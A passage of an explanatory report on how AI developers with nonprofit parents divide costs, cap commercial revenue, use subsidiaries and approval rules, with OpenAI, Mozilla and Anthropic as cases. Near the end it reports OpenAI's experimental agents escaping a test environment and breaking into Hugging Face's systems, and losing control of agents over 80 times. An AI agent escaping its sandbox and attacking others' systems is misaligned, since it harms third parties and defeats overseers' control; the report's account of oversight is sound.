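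The choice can affect prices too. Under the EU framework, a research organisation whose service has no market price may charge its full cost, generally with a profit margin, or negotiate a price at arm's length that covers at least its marginal cost. In this example the full cost is 110 under the usage key and the marginal cost is at most 30, so the developer could justify very different prices for the same service.

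### Faulhaber's test for cross-subsidy

*Cross-Subsidization* (1975), by the economist Gerald Faulhaber, offers a way to detect a subsidy without dividing the joint cost. In an enterprise that supplies several services and breaks even overall, no service subsidises another if the revenue from each service, and from each group of services, is at least its incremental cost and no more than its stand-alone cost, the cost of supplying it by itself. A service that brings in less than its incremental cost burdens the others. If it brings in more than its stand-alone cost, its customers would be better off with a supplier of their own.

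For the developer's commercial side, the incremental cost is 30 and the stand-alone cost is 100 + 30 = 130. Any commercial cost from 30 to 130 is free of cross-subsidy, so 30, 80, 110 and 125 all pass. Tern's two sets of books also pass, because the costs allocated to customers were $2.5 million in one and $5.5 million in the other, and the permitted range is $2.5 million to $6.5 million.

The range is as wide as the joint cost, so the test would rule out most manipulation in a business with few shared costs. It rules out little for an AI developer that spends two-thirds of its computing budget on research and training, but it does detect a commercial side that cannot cover its running costs. If the developer's customers paid only 25, somebody else would be paying at least 5 of the cost of serving them, however the accountants divided the shared costs.

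Faulhaber applied the test to what customers pay, not to the costs that accountants assign. Commercial revenue of 120 lies inside the range. Grants of 6.3 do not cover the 10 it costs to run the free service, so the public side needs outside support of at least 3.7. That money comes from investors or reserves, which also cover the rest of the loss. It does not come from customers, who pay less than the 130 it would cost to serve them alone. To break even with the same sales, the developer would need grants of 20, and both sides would then pass the test.

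The test is much more informative if somebody can establish what the public side would have done alone. Suppose it needed only a smaller model that costs 20 to train. Its stand-alone cost would be 20 + 10 = 30, and customers would add 140 − 30 = 110. The permitted range for the commercial side shrinks from 30–130 to 110–130. The incremental figure of 30 and the Shapley figure of 80 now fail, because both were based on the public side needing the whole model. The usage key's 110 passes at the lower limit, and the income key's 125 also passes.

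A developer's plans might provide evidence on this point. If its research staff asked for a small model and its sales team asked for a large one, the extra cost of training the large model is a commercial cost. The evidence would be weaker at a company like Anthropic, which may never have planned a model for only one of its two purposes. Setting up a separate commercial company would not solve the problem, because the two companies would still have to agree on a price for the model.

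### Arbitrary keys and fixed keys

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and a 1974 sequel that most allocations in company accounts are arbitrary. He called them "incorrigible", meaning that no observation could confirm or refute them. For example, an auditor can check in the logs that customers account for 80% of the text the model processed, but not that the amount of text is the right basis for dividing the cost of training. Thomas thought accountants should avoid allocation where they could and publish statements that don't require it.

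An AI developer could follow that advice by keeping three accounts instead of two. In the example, the commercial account would show 120 − 30 = 90, the public-interest account would show 6.3 − 10 = −3.7, and a joint account would show training costs of 100. The total is the same loss of 13.7. Readers could see that customers contribute 90 towards a model that costs 100, and could then apply any key to the joint account. But managers could make the commercial side look better than it is by putting the sales team's custom models in the joint account, so the developer would still need strict rules on what counts as joint.

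Some decisions also need a single figure, such as whether a government should recover €10 million from a computing centre. An arbitrary rule can still be useful for these decisions if it stays the same from year to year. Suppose the developer uses the usage key in its first year and reports a commercial surplus of 10. In the second year its managers switch to the incremental method and report 90, though nothing else has changed. Donors would think the business had grown when only the formula had changed. If the charter had fixed and published the key in advance, the second year's surplus would again be 10, and any change in the surplus would have to come from prices, costs or use. This answers Thomas only in part, because a fixed key makes the trend meaningful but does not make the level correct. Donors could use the accounts to learn whether the commercial side was taking more of the model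 than before, but not to learn its true cost.

Founders can also manipulate a fixed key at the start by choosing the formula that makes their accounts look best and keeping it. To limit this, a funder could require the developer to publish the incremental and stand-alone figures alongside its chosen key. In the example, the accounts would then show a commercial surplus of 10, within a range from −10 to 90.

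Managers can also change the usage that the key measures. Suppose that the developer triples its free use, perhaps by running automated queries that nobody needs. Customers' share of the text falls from 80% to 57%, so their share of the training cost falls from 80 to 57 and the commercial surplus rises from 10 to 33. The extra free use costs about 20 to run, but that is charged to the public-interest account. Auditors would have to look for this in the usage logs, because the published formula would not have changed.

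Developers sometimes have good reason to change an allocation key. A formula based on text stops working when a developer starts to sell video, and if changes were banned, its accounts would no longer describe its business. International accounting standards generally require companies that voluntarily change an accounting policy to restate earlier years' figures. A developer that changes its allocation key could do the same, and publish the results under both the old and new keys for the year of the switch.

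## Placing the commercial business in a separate company

An organisation can go further than keeping separate accounts and move its commercial work into a separate company. The company signs the customer contracts, employs the sales staff and pays tax on its profits, while the nonprofit parent keeps the grants and the public-interest work. The two still share some costs, but the sales no longer count as the parent's income, so a cap on the parent's income alone does not limit them.

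### Capping the parent or the whole group

Suppose Tern Lab moves its customers to Tern Services, a subsidiary it owns outright. Tern Lab still receives $7.5 million a year in grants. Tern Services sells $20 million of access to the model and pays Tern Lab a $1 million dividend.

| What the cap covers | Commercial income | Total income | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern alone, with the dividend as investment income | $0 | $8.5 million | 0% |
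| Tern alone, with the dividend as commercial income | $1 million | $8.5 million | 11.8% |
| Tern and Tern Services together | $20 million | $27.5 million | 72.7% |

If Tern's charter treats the dividend as investment income, the subsidiary loosens the cap. The dividend raises Tern's other income to $8.5 million, so under a 30% cap Tern could sell $3.64 million in its own name, up from $3.21 million. A 30% cap on the whole group would leave out the dividend, which only moves money from one member to another, and would limit all sales to $3.21 million, about a sixth of what Tern Services sells.

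A group cap needs a rule for deciding which companies belong to the group. Counting only majority-owned companies would exclude OpenAI, because the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of it, while counting every company whose board the parent appoints would include it. A compromise would count sales in proportion to ownership, which would attribute about $13 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion in sales to the Foundation. But the Foundation could then reduce its commercial share by selling stock, even though OpenAI would depend on its customers as much as before.

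### Pricing what passes between parent and company

Money, people and technology move between the two entities, and somebody has to price each of them.

| Flow | Usual basis for the price | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | None: the company's board decides how much profit to pay out | A growing company may pay nothing for years |
| Royalties for a model or a name | What an unrelated company would pay for the same licence | Few comparable licences exist for a leading model |
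| Shared staff | Cost, divided by hours worked | The hours are often estimates |
| Computing | Market price or cost per hour | The two can differ widely when machines are scarce |
| Sale of patents, code or model weights | An independent valuation | A low price moves public value out for good |

An arm's-length price is the price two unrelated parties would have agreed. Charging a different price matters little when the parent owns the whole company. If Tern's model is worth a royalty of $4 million a year and Tern Services pays only $1 million, the other $3 million stays in a company that belongs to Tern. If Tern owns only 26% of Tern Services, then before tax it recovers $780,000 of the shortfall through its stake, and the other shareholders gain $2.22 million at the charity's expense.

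According to OpenAI's tax return for 2024, its nonprofit required contracts with its subsidiaries to be at arm's length or on terms that favored the nonprofit. The treasurer's pay is a small example. The return lists 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related companies, but the nonprofit paid only $12,933, or about 7% of the treasurer's pay, which it described as a conservative estimate of the time involved. The companies also paid the nonprofit's eight independent directors, who oversaw the business on the charity's behalf. Most of them received between $99,000 and $144,000 for the year.

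### US tax on payments from a controlled company

A US nonprofit can normally exclude royalties, dividends, interest and rent from its taxable income. Without a further rule, a charity could avoid tax on its subsidiary's profit by charging the subsidiary a large royalty. The subsidiary would deduct the royalty from its profit, and the charity would receive it tax-free.

Under section 512(b)(13) of the Internal Revenue Code, a tax-exempt parent must treat interest, annuities, royalties and rent from an entity it controls as unrelated business income to the extent that the payment reduces the entity's net unrelated income or increases its net unrelated loss. Control means owning more than 50% of a corporation's stock by vote or value, or more than 50% of the profits or capital of a partnership. The rule does not cover dividends because the company has already paid tax on the profits it distributes.

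Suppose Tern Services earns $10 million from unrelated business before it pays Tern anything. The tax at the 21% federal corporate rate is as follows.

| Payment to Tern | Company's tax | Tern's tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend, paid from what is left after tax | $2.1 million | $0 | $2.1 million |
| $4 million royalty, Tern owns over 50% | $1.26 million | $0.84 million | $2.1 million |
| $4 million royalty, Tern owns 50% or less and does not otherwise control it | $1.26 million | $0 | $1.26 million |

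The rule removes the tax advantage of a royalty over a dividend only if the parent controls the subsidiary and the subsidiary's business is unrelated to the parent's purpose. The subsidiary's income counts as unrelated if it would have been unrelated had the subsidiary been a charity with the parent's purposes. A parent whose charter makes deployment its mission could therefore argue that the subsidiary has no unrelated income and that the royalty is tax-free.

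Control for tax purposes also differs from control in the ordinary sense. In its 2024 return, OpenAI's nonprofit said it governed the whole enterprise but answered "No" when asked whether it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13). The two statements are compatible because the nonprofit held only a small investment interest and exercised its power through a management company. The position since the restructuring is less clear, because the Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI by value but alone appoints the directors, which might count as holding most of the vote.

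### OpenAI's company and its profit cap, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, promised the nonprofit everything above the cap, and said it expected lower multiples for later investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. The current caps were never fully public, so outsiders could not work out what the nonprofit's claim was worth.

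OpenAI moved its research into its commercial company, and the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell to $3.3 million. After that, a revenue cap on the nonprofit alone would have covered almost no revenue, even in the years when ChatGPT became one of the world's best-selling AI products.

OpenAI's profit cap lasted until investors had enough leverage to remove it. The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have become debt if the cap had stayed. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, then promised $40 billion, half of it conditional on the restructuring and the end of the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. The Fed's limit on underwriting had also loosened under pressure from the firms it restrained, but OpenAI's investors could apply pressure more directly by attaching conditions to their funding.

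OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no special control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) put the stake then under discussion at roughly 9% to 19% of the company. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, the recapitalisation of October 2025 gave the Foundation its present 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and its power over the board. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune.

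Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps. The real caps are unknown, so suppose that investors and employees could together receive up to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the warrant and any later dilution of the 26%.

| Total profits paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the profit cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
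|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation is better off at every level below about $1.35 trillion and worse off above it. It gave up a claim on extraordinary profits in return for a larger share of ordinary ones. That is sensible for a charity that wants to make grants soon, but it gives up most of the protection the cap was designed to provide if one company captures an enormous share of the wealth AI creates.

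Elon Musk, an early donor, sued over OpenAI's shift toward making a profit. In May 2026 a federal judge adopted an advisory jury's finding that his charitable-trust claims were filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Musk's competition claims went forward separately.

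### What the 2024 tax return captured

In 2024, its last full year under the old structure, the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and $686,838 in investment income. It drew down its cash to give away $7.6 million, mostly for AI safety research. It reported no income from services and no unrelated business income. On these figures its commercial share was 0%, although the companies it controlled received billions of dollars from customers.

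The balance sheet was just as uninformative. The nonprofit ended 2024 with $14.7 million in assets, almost all cash. A year later, after the restructuring had turned its rights into shares, it reported $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of share rights, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. Its earlier control of the company and claim on profits above the cap were presumably worth a great deal, but neither appeared on the 2024 return at anything like that value.

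Brian Mittendorf, a nonprofit accounting specialist, cautioned that the forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI did or how far its activities served its charitable mission, according to WTOP. The return supports his point. It lists a free version of one of the company's models and early research on its Sora video generator among the year's charitable achievements, but the only programme costs it reports are the $7.7 million that the nonprofit itself spent. It does not show how that spending relates to the achievements. The nonprofit also reported that no independent audit covered its accounts, either alone or as part of a group.

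### Free services under the 2025 agreement

The restructuring also changed how the company supplies the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the two to sign a Support and Services Agreement, under which the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research, intellectual property, models and other tools that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. Any access to research or intellectual property must preserve its value. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The agreement can't end without the nonprofit's written consent.

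The commercial side deliberately subsidizes the public-interest side through this arrangement. If the company supplies computing and staff worth $10 million, the Foundation bears $2.6 million of the cost through its 26% stake and the other shareholders bear $7.4 million. The company and the Foundation also don't have to negotiate a price each time the Foundation wants something.

If the company helps the Foundation for free, however, outsiders may not be able to see how much support the Foundation received. An invoice would show the amount, but free help may not appear in the Foundation's tax return, which excludes donated services from revenue. The agreement should therefore require both sides to record the hours and their cost, even though no money changes hands. A cap on commercial revenue should not count the help as a gift. If it did, $10 million of the company's own computing would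 allow the Foundation another $4.3 million of sales under a 30% limit.

By September 2026 the agreement was still not public, and Not For Private Gain (2026) rated compliance with it as potentially deficient. It found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. These gaps are weak evidence of a breach, because the company must supply only what the nonprofit reasonably requires and nobody outside knows what it has asked for. But the right to decide disputes is less useful when nearly all the directors who would use it also sit on the company's board.

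The Foundation's money could also end up benefiting the company. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. Not For Private Gain objected that the Foundation may be paying for things the company would otherwise have funded itself. A similar problem would arise if a charity spent a Foundation grant on OpenAI subscriptions, since the money would come back to the group as sales.

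### Mozilla's wholly owned company

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, has used a similar structure for longer and without outside shareholders. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 as a taxable company that it owns outright. The corporation earns most of its money from search engines, above all Google, which pays to be the default in Firefox.

The Mozilla Foundation publishes consolidated accounts, which combine its own figures with its subsidiaries'. They show revenue of about $653 million in 2023, of which about $495 million, or 76%, was royalties, mainly from search deals. A cap on the foundation alone would not have applied to these royalties. If commercial revenue had been capped at 30% of the group's total, Mozilla would have needed about $1.2 billion of other income to keep them, several times what it had. Anyone can calculate Mozilla's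 commercial share from the consolidated accounts, which nobody could do for OpenAI from its 2024 return.

Because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, no investor can demand a change of structure in return for money, and no outsider profits if the royalty is set too low. But Mozilla can't sell shares in the corporation to raise as much as OpenAI did without giving up that advantage.

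Mozilla's charity fully owns its commercial corporation but still depends on the corporation's customers. Eric Muhlheim, the corporation's chief financial officer, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google in 2025. He said that Firefox brought in about 90% of the corporation's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google, which makes a rival browser. The government wanted to ban such payments. The judge allowed them to continue on non-exclusive terms, but a ban could have removed most of the charity's funding.

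### A small parent with one large holding

A subsidiary gives the commercial side its own contracts, bank accounts and tax returns, which makes direct costs much easier to trace. It also protects the charity's tax exemption, since the law generally doesn't treat the subsidiary's business as the charity's. But it can make sales less visible to the public, because US nonprofits must publish their tax returns while private companies need not publish their accounts. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. For example, Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report from The Information that the company expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027. A charter that allows a subsidiary should therefore require it to publish audited accounts.

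Limited liability is the other main benefit. If Tern Services fails, its creditors can usually claim only the company's assets, and Tern keeps its grants. This protects a parent less if its wealth consists of shares in the company. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would normally have no claim on the Foundation, but the Foundation's shares might be worth very little.

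The Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so it is unlikely to pay dividends, and the Foundation will probably have to sell shares to make large grants. Its $25 billion spending commitment equals about 15% of its holding at the end of 2025. Selling would make it less dependent on OpenAI, and it could keep its power to appoint the board, which comes from a separate class of stock. Keeping the shares would let it benefit from any future growth, but would also preserve its conflict of interest over unsafe products. The warrant increases that conflict because it pays out only if the share price multiplies.

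US law limits such concentration for private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one family or company. They must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year and, together with their insiders, may hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Five percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that neither rule applies because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

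Regulators have sometimes preferred that a charity hold a larger stake in the company. When Health Net, a California nonprofit health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, they required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, according to The Conversation. This gave the foundation most of the gains from the company's growth, but also exposed it to most of the losses.

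## Requiring approval for major shifts

The OpenAI Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI's stock, which is not enough to run the company by voting its shares. Apart from choosing directors, it can influence OpenAI mainly through the decisions that require its approval. Revenue caps and separate accounts measure activity that has already happened, usually over a year. An approval rule applies before a decision takes effect, but it covers only the decisions its drafters thought to list.

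### The parts of an approval rule

Suppose that a funder gives Tern Lab $3 million a year and wants a say over its large contracts. The rule needs six parts.

| Part | Tern's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any contract, or group of related contracts, worth more than $1 million a year |
| Decider | A committee of the funder's trustees |
| Information | The draft contract and its expected effect on Tern's commercial share |
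| Time allowed | 30 days after the committee has the complete file |
| Silence | Counts as consent |
| Remedy for a breach | The funder may withhold its next payment |

Companies can structure deals to avoid a precise trigger. Without the words "or group of related contracts", Tern could split a $2 million deal into three contracts and sign them without needing approval. A vague trigger such as "any major change of direction" is harder to avoid, but it leaves Tern's managers to judge whether the rule applies to them.

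The funder must also choose whether Tern needs the committee's consent before signing or only has to give notice. With notice, Tern must tell the committee and wait, and the committee can use whatever powers it already has. That may be enough for a funder that can cancel next year's $3 million, but it does little for a donor whose money Tern has already spent. Wikimedia's managers need only notify their board of exceptional contracts, but that board can overrule them.

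Counting the committee's silence as consent is reasonable for a contract that Tern can end next year, even though an overworked committee will then approve everything it has no time to read. For something irreversible, such as selling the model, it is reasonable to count silence as refusal, even though this rule lets the committee block a contract without giving a reason.

The remedy should cost Tern more than it gains from a breach. If the funder pays quarterly and can withhold only one payment, Tern loses $750,000 by signing a $2 million contract without asking for approval.

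### OpenAI's agreement with California

California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and could have gone to court over OpenAI's restructuring. In a memorandum of October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object, relying on a list of commitments. Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it does any of the following:

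- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
- amends the part of its charter that states its mission;
- agrees to a sale of material assets or a "deemed liquidation event", a term from venture finance that usually covers mergers and sales of the whole business;
- issues more Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint directors;
- creates or issues other shares that can vote on electing directors, with exceptions for one class of stock;
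- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These rights last as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general is therefore notified of a deal only when the nonprofit is considering whether to allow it.

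| Part | Nonprofit's approval (paragraph 7) | Notice to the attorney general (paragraph 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Six corporate changes | Four corporate changes |
| Decider | The nonprofit | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Information | Not specified in the memorandum | All material facts, plus anything material the attorney general requests |
| Time allowed | No limit | At least 21 days |
| Silence | Blocks the change | Lets the change go ahead |
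| Remedy for a breach | No fixed penalty; disputes go to a San Francisco court | The same |

Under paragraph 20, a notice that lacks required information doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the notice period with a two-page summary. The attorney general may also hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. The nonprofit's obligation to pay covers only the four matters that require notice, so if the attorney general wanted an economist to study OpenAI's advertising business, California would have to pay.

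All the triggers concern who owns the company, who governs it and where it is based. The memorandum sets no cap on revenue, no duty to keep separate accounts, and no trigger for a new line of business or a rising commercial share. OpenAI could triple its sales or move most of its researchers onto paid products without asking the nonprofit or telling the state in advance. The attorney general could learn of such a shift from the company's yearly public report on its mission or at the regular meetings OpenAI must hold with state officials, which are quarterly for senior company staff.

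Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so it needed no list of decisions requiring its approval. Not For Private Gain called the change a significant downgrade from that control. Under the new structure, the nonprofit has no right to approve ordinary business decisions unless they concern safety.

Safety is a large exception. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions, but the contract isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether a commercial decision with safety consequences, such as selling a model to an army, needs the committee's consent.

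Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, issued its own Statement of No Objection the day after California signed. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The statement largely matches California's terms, including the written approvals and the 21 days' notice, but it omits the notice of a move from California and adds no commercial trigger.

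### The first year

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. It also had a contract with the Pentagon and, about two months after the memorandum, signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. None of these decisions appears to have needed approval under paragraph 7 or notice under paragraph 19. In its September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that OpenAI had made any of the six changes without approval, and it identified no event that required notice to the states. OpenAI seems to have followed these rules through a year of rapid commercial change because they do not cover that kind of change.

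The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that anyone at the nonprofit can say no to the company. It weakens a claim made in 2025 by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the committee's powers date only from September 2024, and outsiders don't know when the two delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost.

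In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was not required. The models were still in testing, so a committee that reviewed only finished models before release would have had no occasion to intervene. On paper, the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings.

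Not For Private Gain, a group that studies these agreements closely, also graded 20 commitments that the two states had secured. It could confirm only five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The deadlines for the other two had not arrived.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to either assessment point by point. In a letter to Bonta about an earlier petition, it said that its critics had "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit would continue to control the company (OpenAI, 2025).

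On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the memorandum. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts, although the memorandum requires it to keep the attorney general's office informed. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

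California is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every four minutes. A court could count violations more broadly, for example by the number of people misled. The orders and the surrender of profits matter much more, and no court has yet ruled on them.

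### Directors on both sides

A consent rule is meant for cases where one person asks for approval and another decides. Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. If the company proposes to sell a major asset, those nine can vote for the sale as company directors and then approve it as Foundation directors.

The memorandum dealt with this by requiring a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The two would still lose any vote in which the other nine agreed. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

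Customers have influence on the board too. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, and that board chair Bret Taylor runs a company that is an OpenAI partner.

Shareholders have limited power over the board. They can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Because the Foundation owns 26% of the stock, holders of about 90% of the rest would have to vote together to remove a director it supported. If new share sales cut its stake to 20%, the required 90% would fall to about 83%.

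Filling the Foundation's board with people who have no role in the company would remove the overlap, but they would know less about the business and would depend on its managers for information. A smaller change would be to leave decisions under paragraph 7 to the directors who serve only the nonprofit. There are only two of them, so the Foundation would need to appoint more to avoid concentrating so much power.

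### The board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits and needed nobody's consent. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the three outside directors who had removed him resigned, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts.

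OpenAI's board had the legal authority it needed, but the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing, and its staff could leave for a competitor. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of an organisation with few researchers and no funding. A revenue cap is meant to prevent this kind of dependence. Once the dependence exists, no approval rule can make up for it.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly, so the episode doesn't prove that a board can never win. According to a New Yorker article discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, director Ilya Sutskever had collected about 70 pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman but sent them to colleagues as disappearing messages. The public saw almost none of this evidence while staff and investors were choosing sides.

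A board can refuse consent more easily than it can dismiss a chief executive. If it rejects a sale, the company carries on as before unless investors persuade the board to change its mind, whereas investors can undo a dismissal by making the new leadership unworkable. But investors can also make it expensive for the company to keep its existing structure, as they did with the conditions on OpenAI's 2024 funding.

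### What Anthropic's trust can block

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such list of vetoes. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the single Class T share that gives the trust its board seats generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters, and the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "protective provisions" that entitle the trust to notice of certain major actions, which is not a right to stop them. If Anthropic decided to carry advertising or sign a military contract, the trustees could object only through the directors they had chosen.

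Even that route has an obstacle, because the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to fill the fourth of its seats on the seven-member board or to remove the director who holds it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. On their own, the trustees can therefore install three directors who oppose a deal, but they need a fourth vote to stop it.

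The founders hold the stronger veto over transactions because their 50.1% of the general vote should let them block a merger that needs shareholders' approval.

Whether shareholders can take away the trust's powers matters as much as the powers themselves. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that, as a deliberate failsafe against the trustees, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the 2026 prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions in that case.

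OpenAI's nonprofit has the longer list of formal powers, but the trustees of Anthropic's trust are more independent because they have no financial stake in the company. In 2023, Anthropic's general counsel assured customers and investors that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

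### The proposed California commission

A proposed ballot measure in California would have created a seven-member public commission to regulate large AI companies with nonprofit or public benefit status. The commission would have approved or rejected the companies' plans for fulfilling their public commitments. It could also have overseen some major financial transactions, carried out audits and issued binding orders.

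The remedies were far harsher than any in OpenAI's memorandum. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), civil penalties would start at 5% of a company's annual gross revenue and could reach 100% if it left a violation uncorrected. For OpenAI, 5% would be about $2.5 billion. Executives who knowingly broke the rules could owe up to $10 million per violation, and wilful misconduct such as obstructing an investigation could lead to prison.

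Companies would pay for the commission through a charge of 1% to 2% of their revenue in California. A company with $50 billion in sales, a tenth of them in California, would pay $50 million to $100 million a year. The Legislative Analyst expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, so one or two large companies might cover the cost.

A serious flaw in the proposal was that it applied only to companies with public-interest status. Google and Meta, as ordinary corporations, would have had no plan to submit. Anthropic could have escaped the commission by ceasing to be a PBC, and a new developer would have had a good reason never to become one. A rule for every developer above a certain size would avoid this, but ordinary companies have made no public commitments for the commission to enforce.

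The measure does not appear to have become law. The Legislative Analyst reviewed it in January 2026, a step California requires before supporters collect signatures. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI ten months later rested on existing law.

### A trigger list for commercial shifts

A nonprofit, trust or funder could fill the gap in OpenAI's memorandum by listing the commercial changes that require approval. In the model below, nonprofit directors who have their own staff and no role in the company decide on each request, and the attorney general receives a copy. The thresholds are illustrative.

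| Trigger | Rule | If the deciders are silent |
|---|---|---|
| A new source of income, such as advertising, after a pilot of up to 90 days | Consent within 30 days | Approved |
| A first sale for military, police or intelligence use, or a major extension of one | Consent within 30 days | Refused |
| One customer would supply more than 10% of income | Consent within 30 days | Approved |
| The commercial share of income or computing rises by 5 percentage points in a year | Notice; consent if it would rise by 10 | Refused |
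| An exclusive licence to a leading model | Consent within 60 days | Refused |
| A purchase commitment above a quarter of yearly revenue | Consent within 60 days | Refused |
| A large contract with a company in which a director or executive holds shares | Consent within 30 days | Refused |
| A stock-market listing | Consent within 60 days | Refused |
| A change to the cap, the definition of commercial revenue or the allocation key | Consent within 60 days | Refused |

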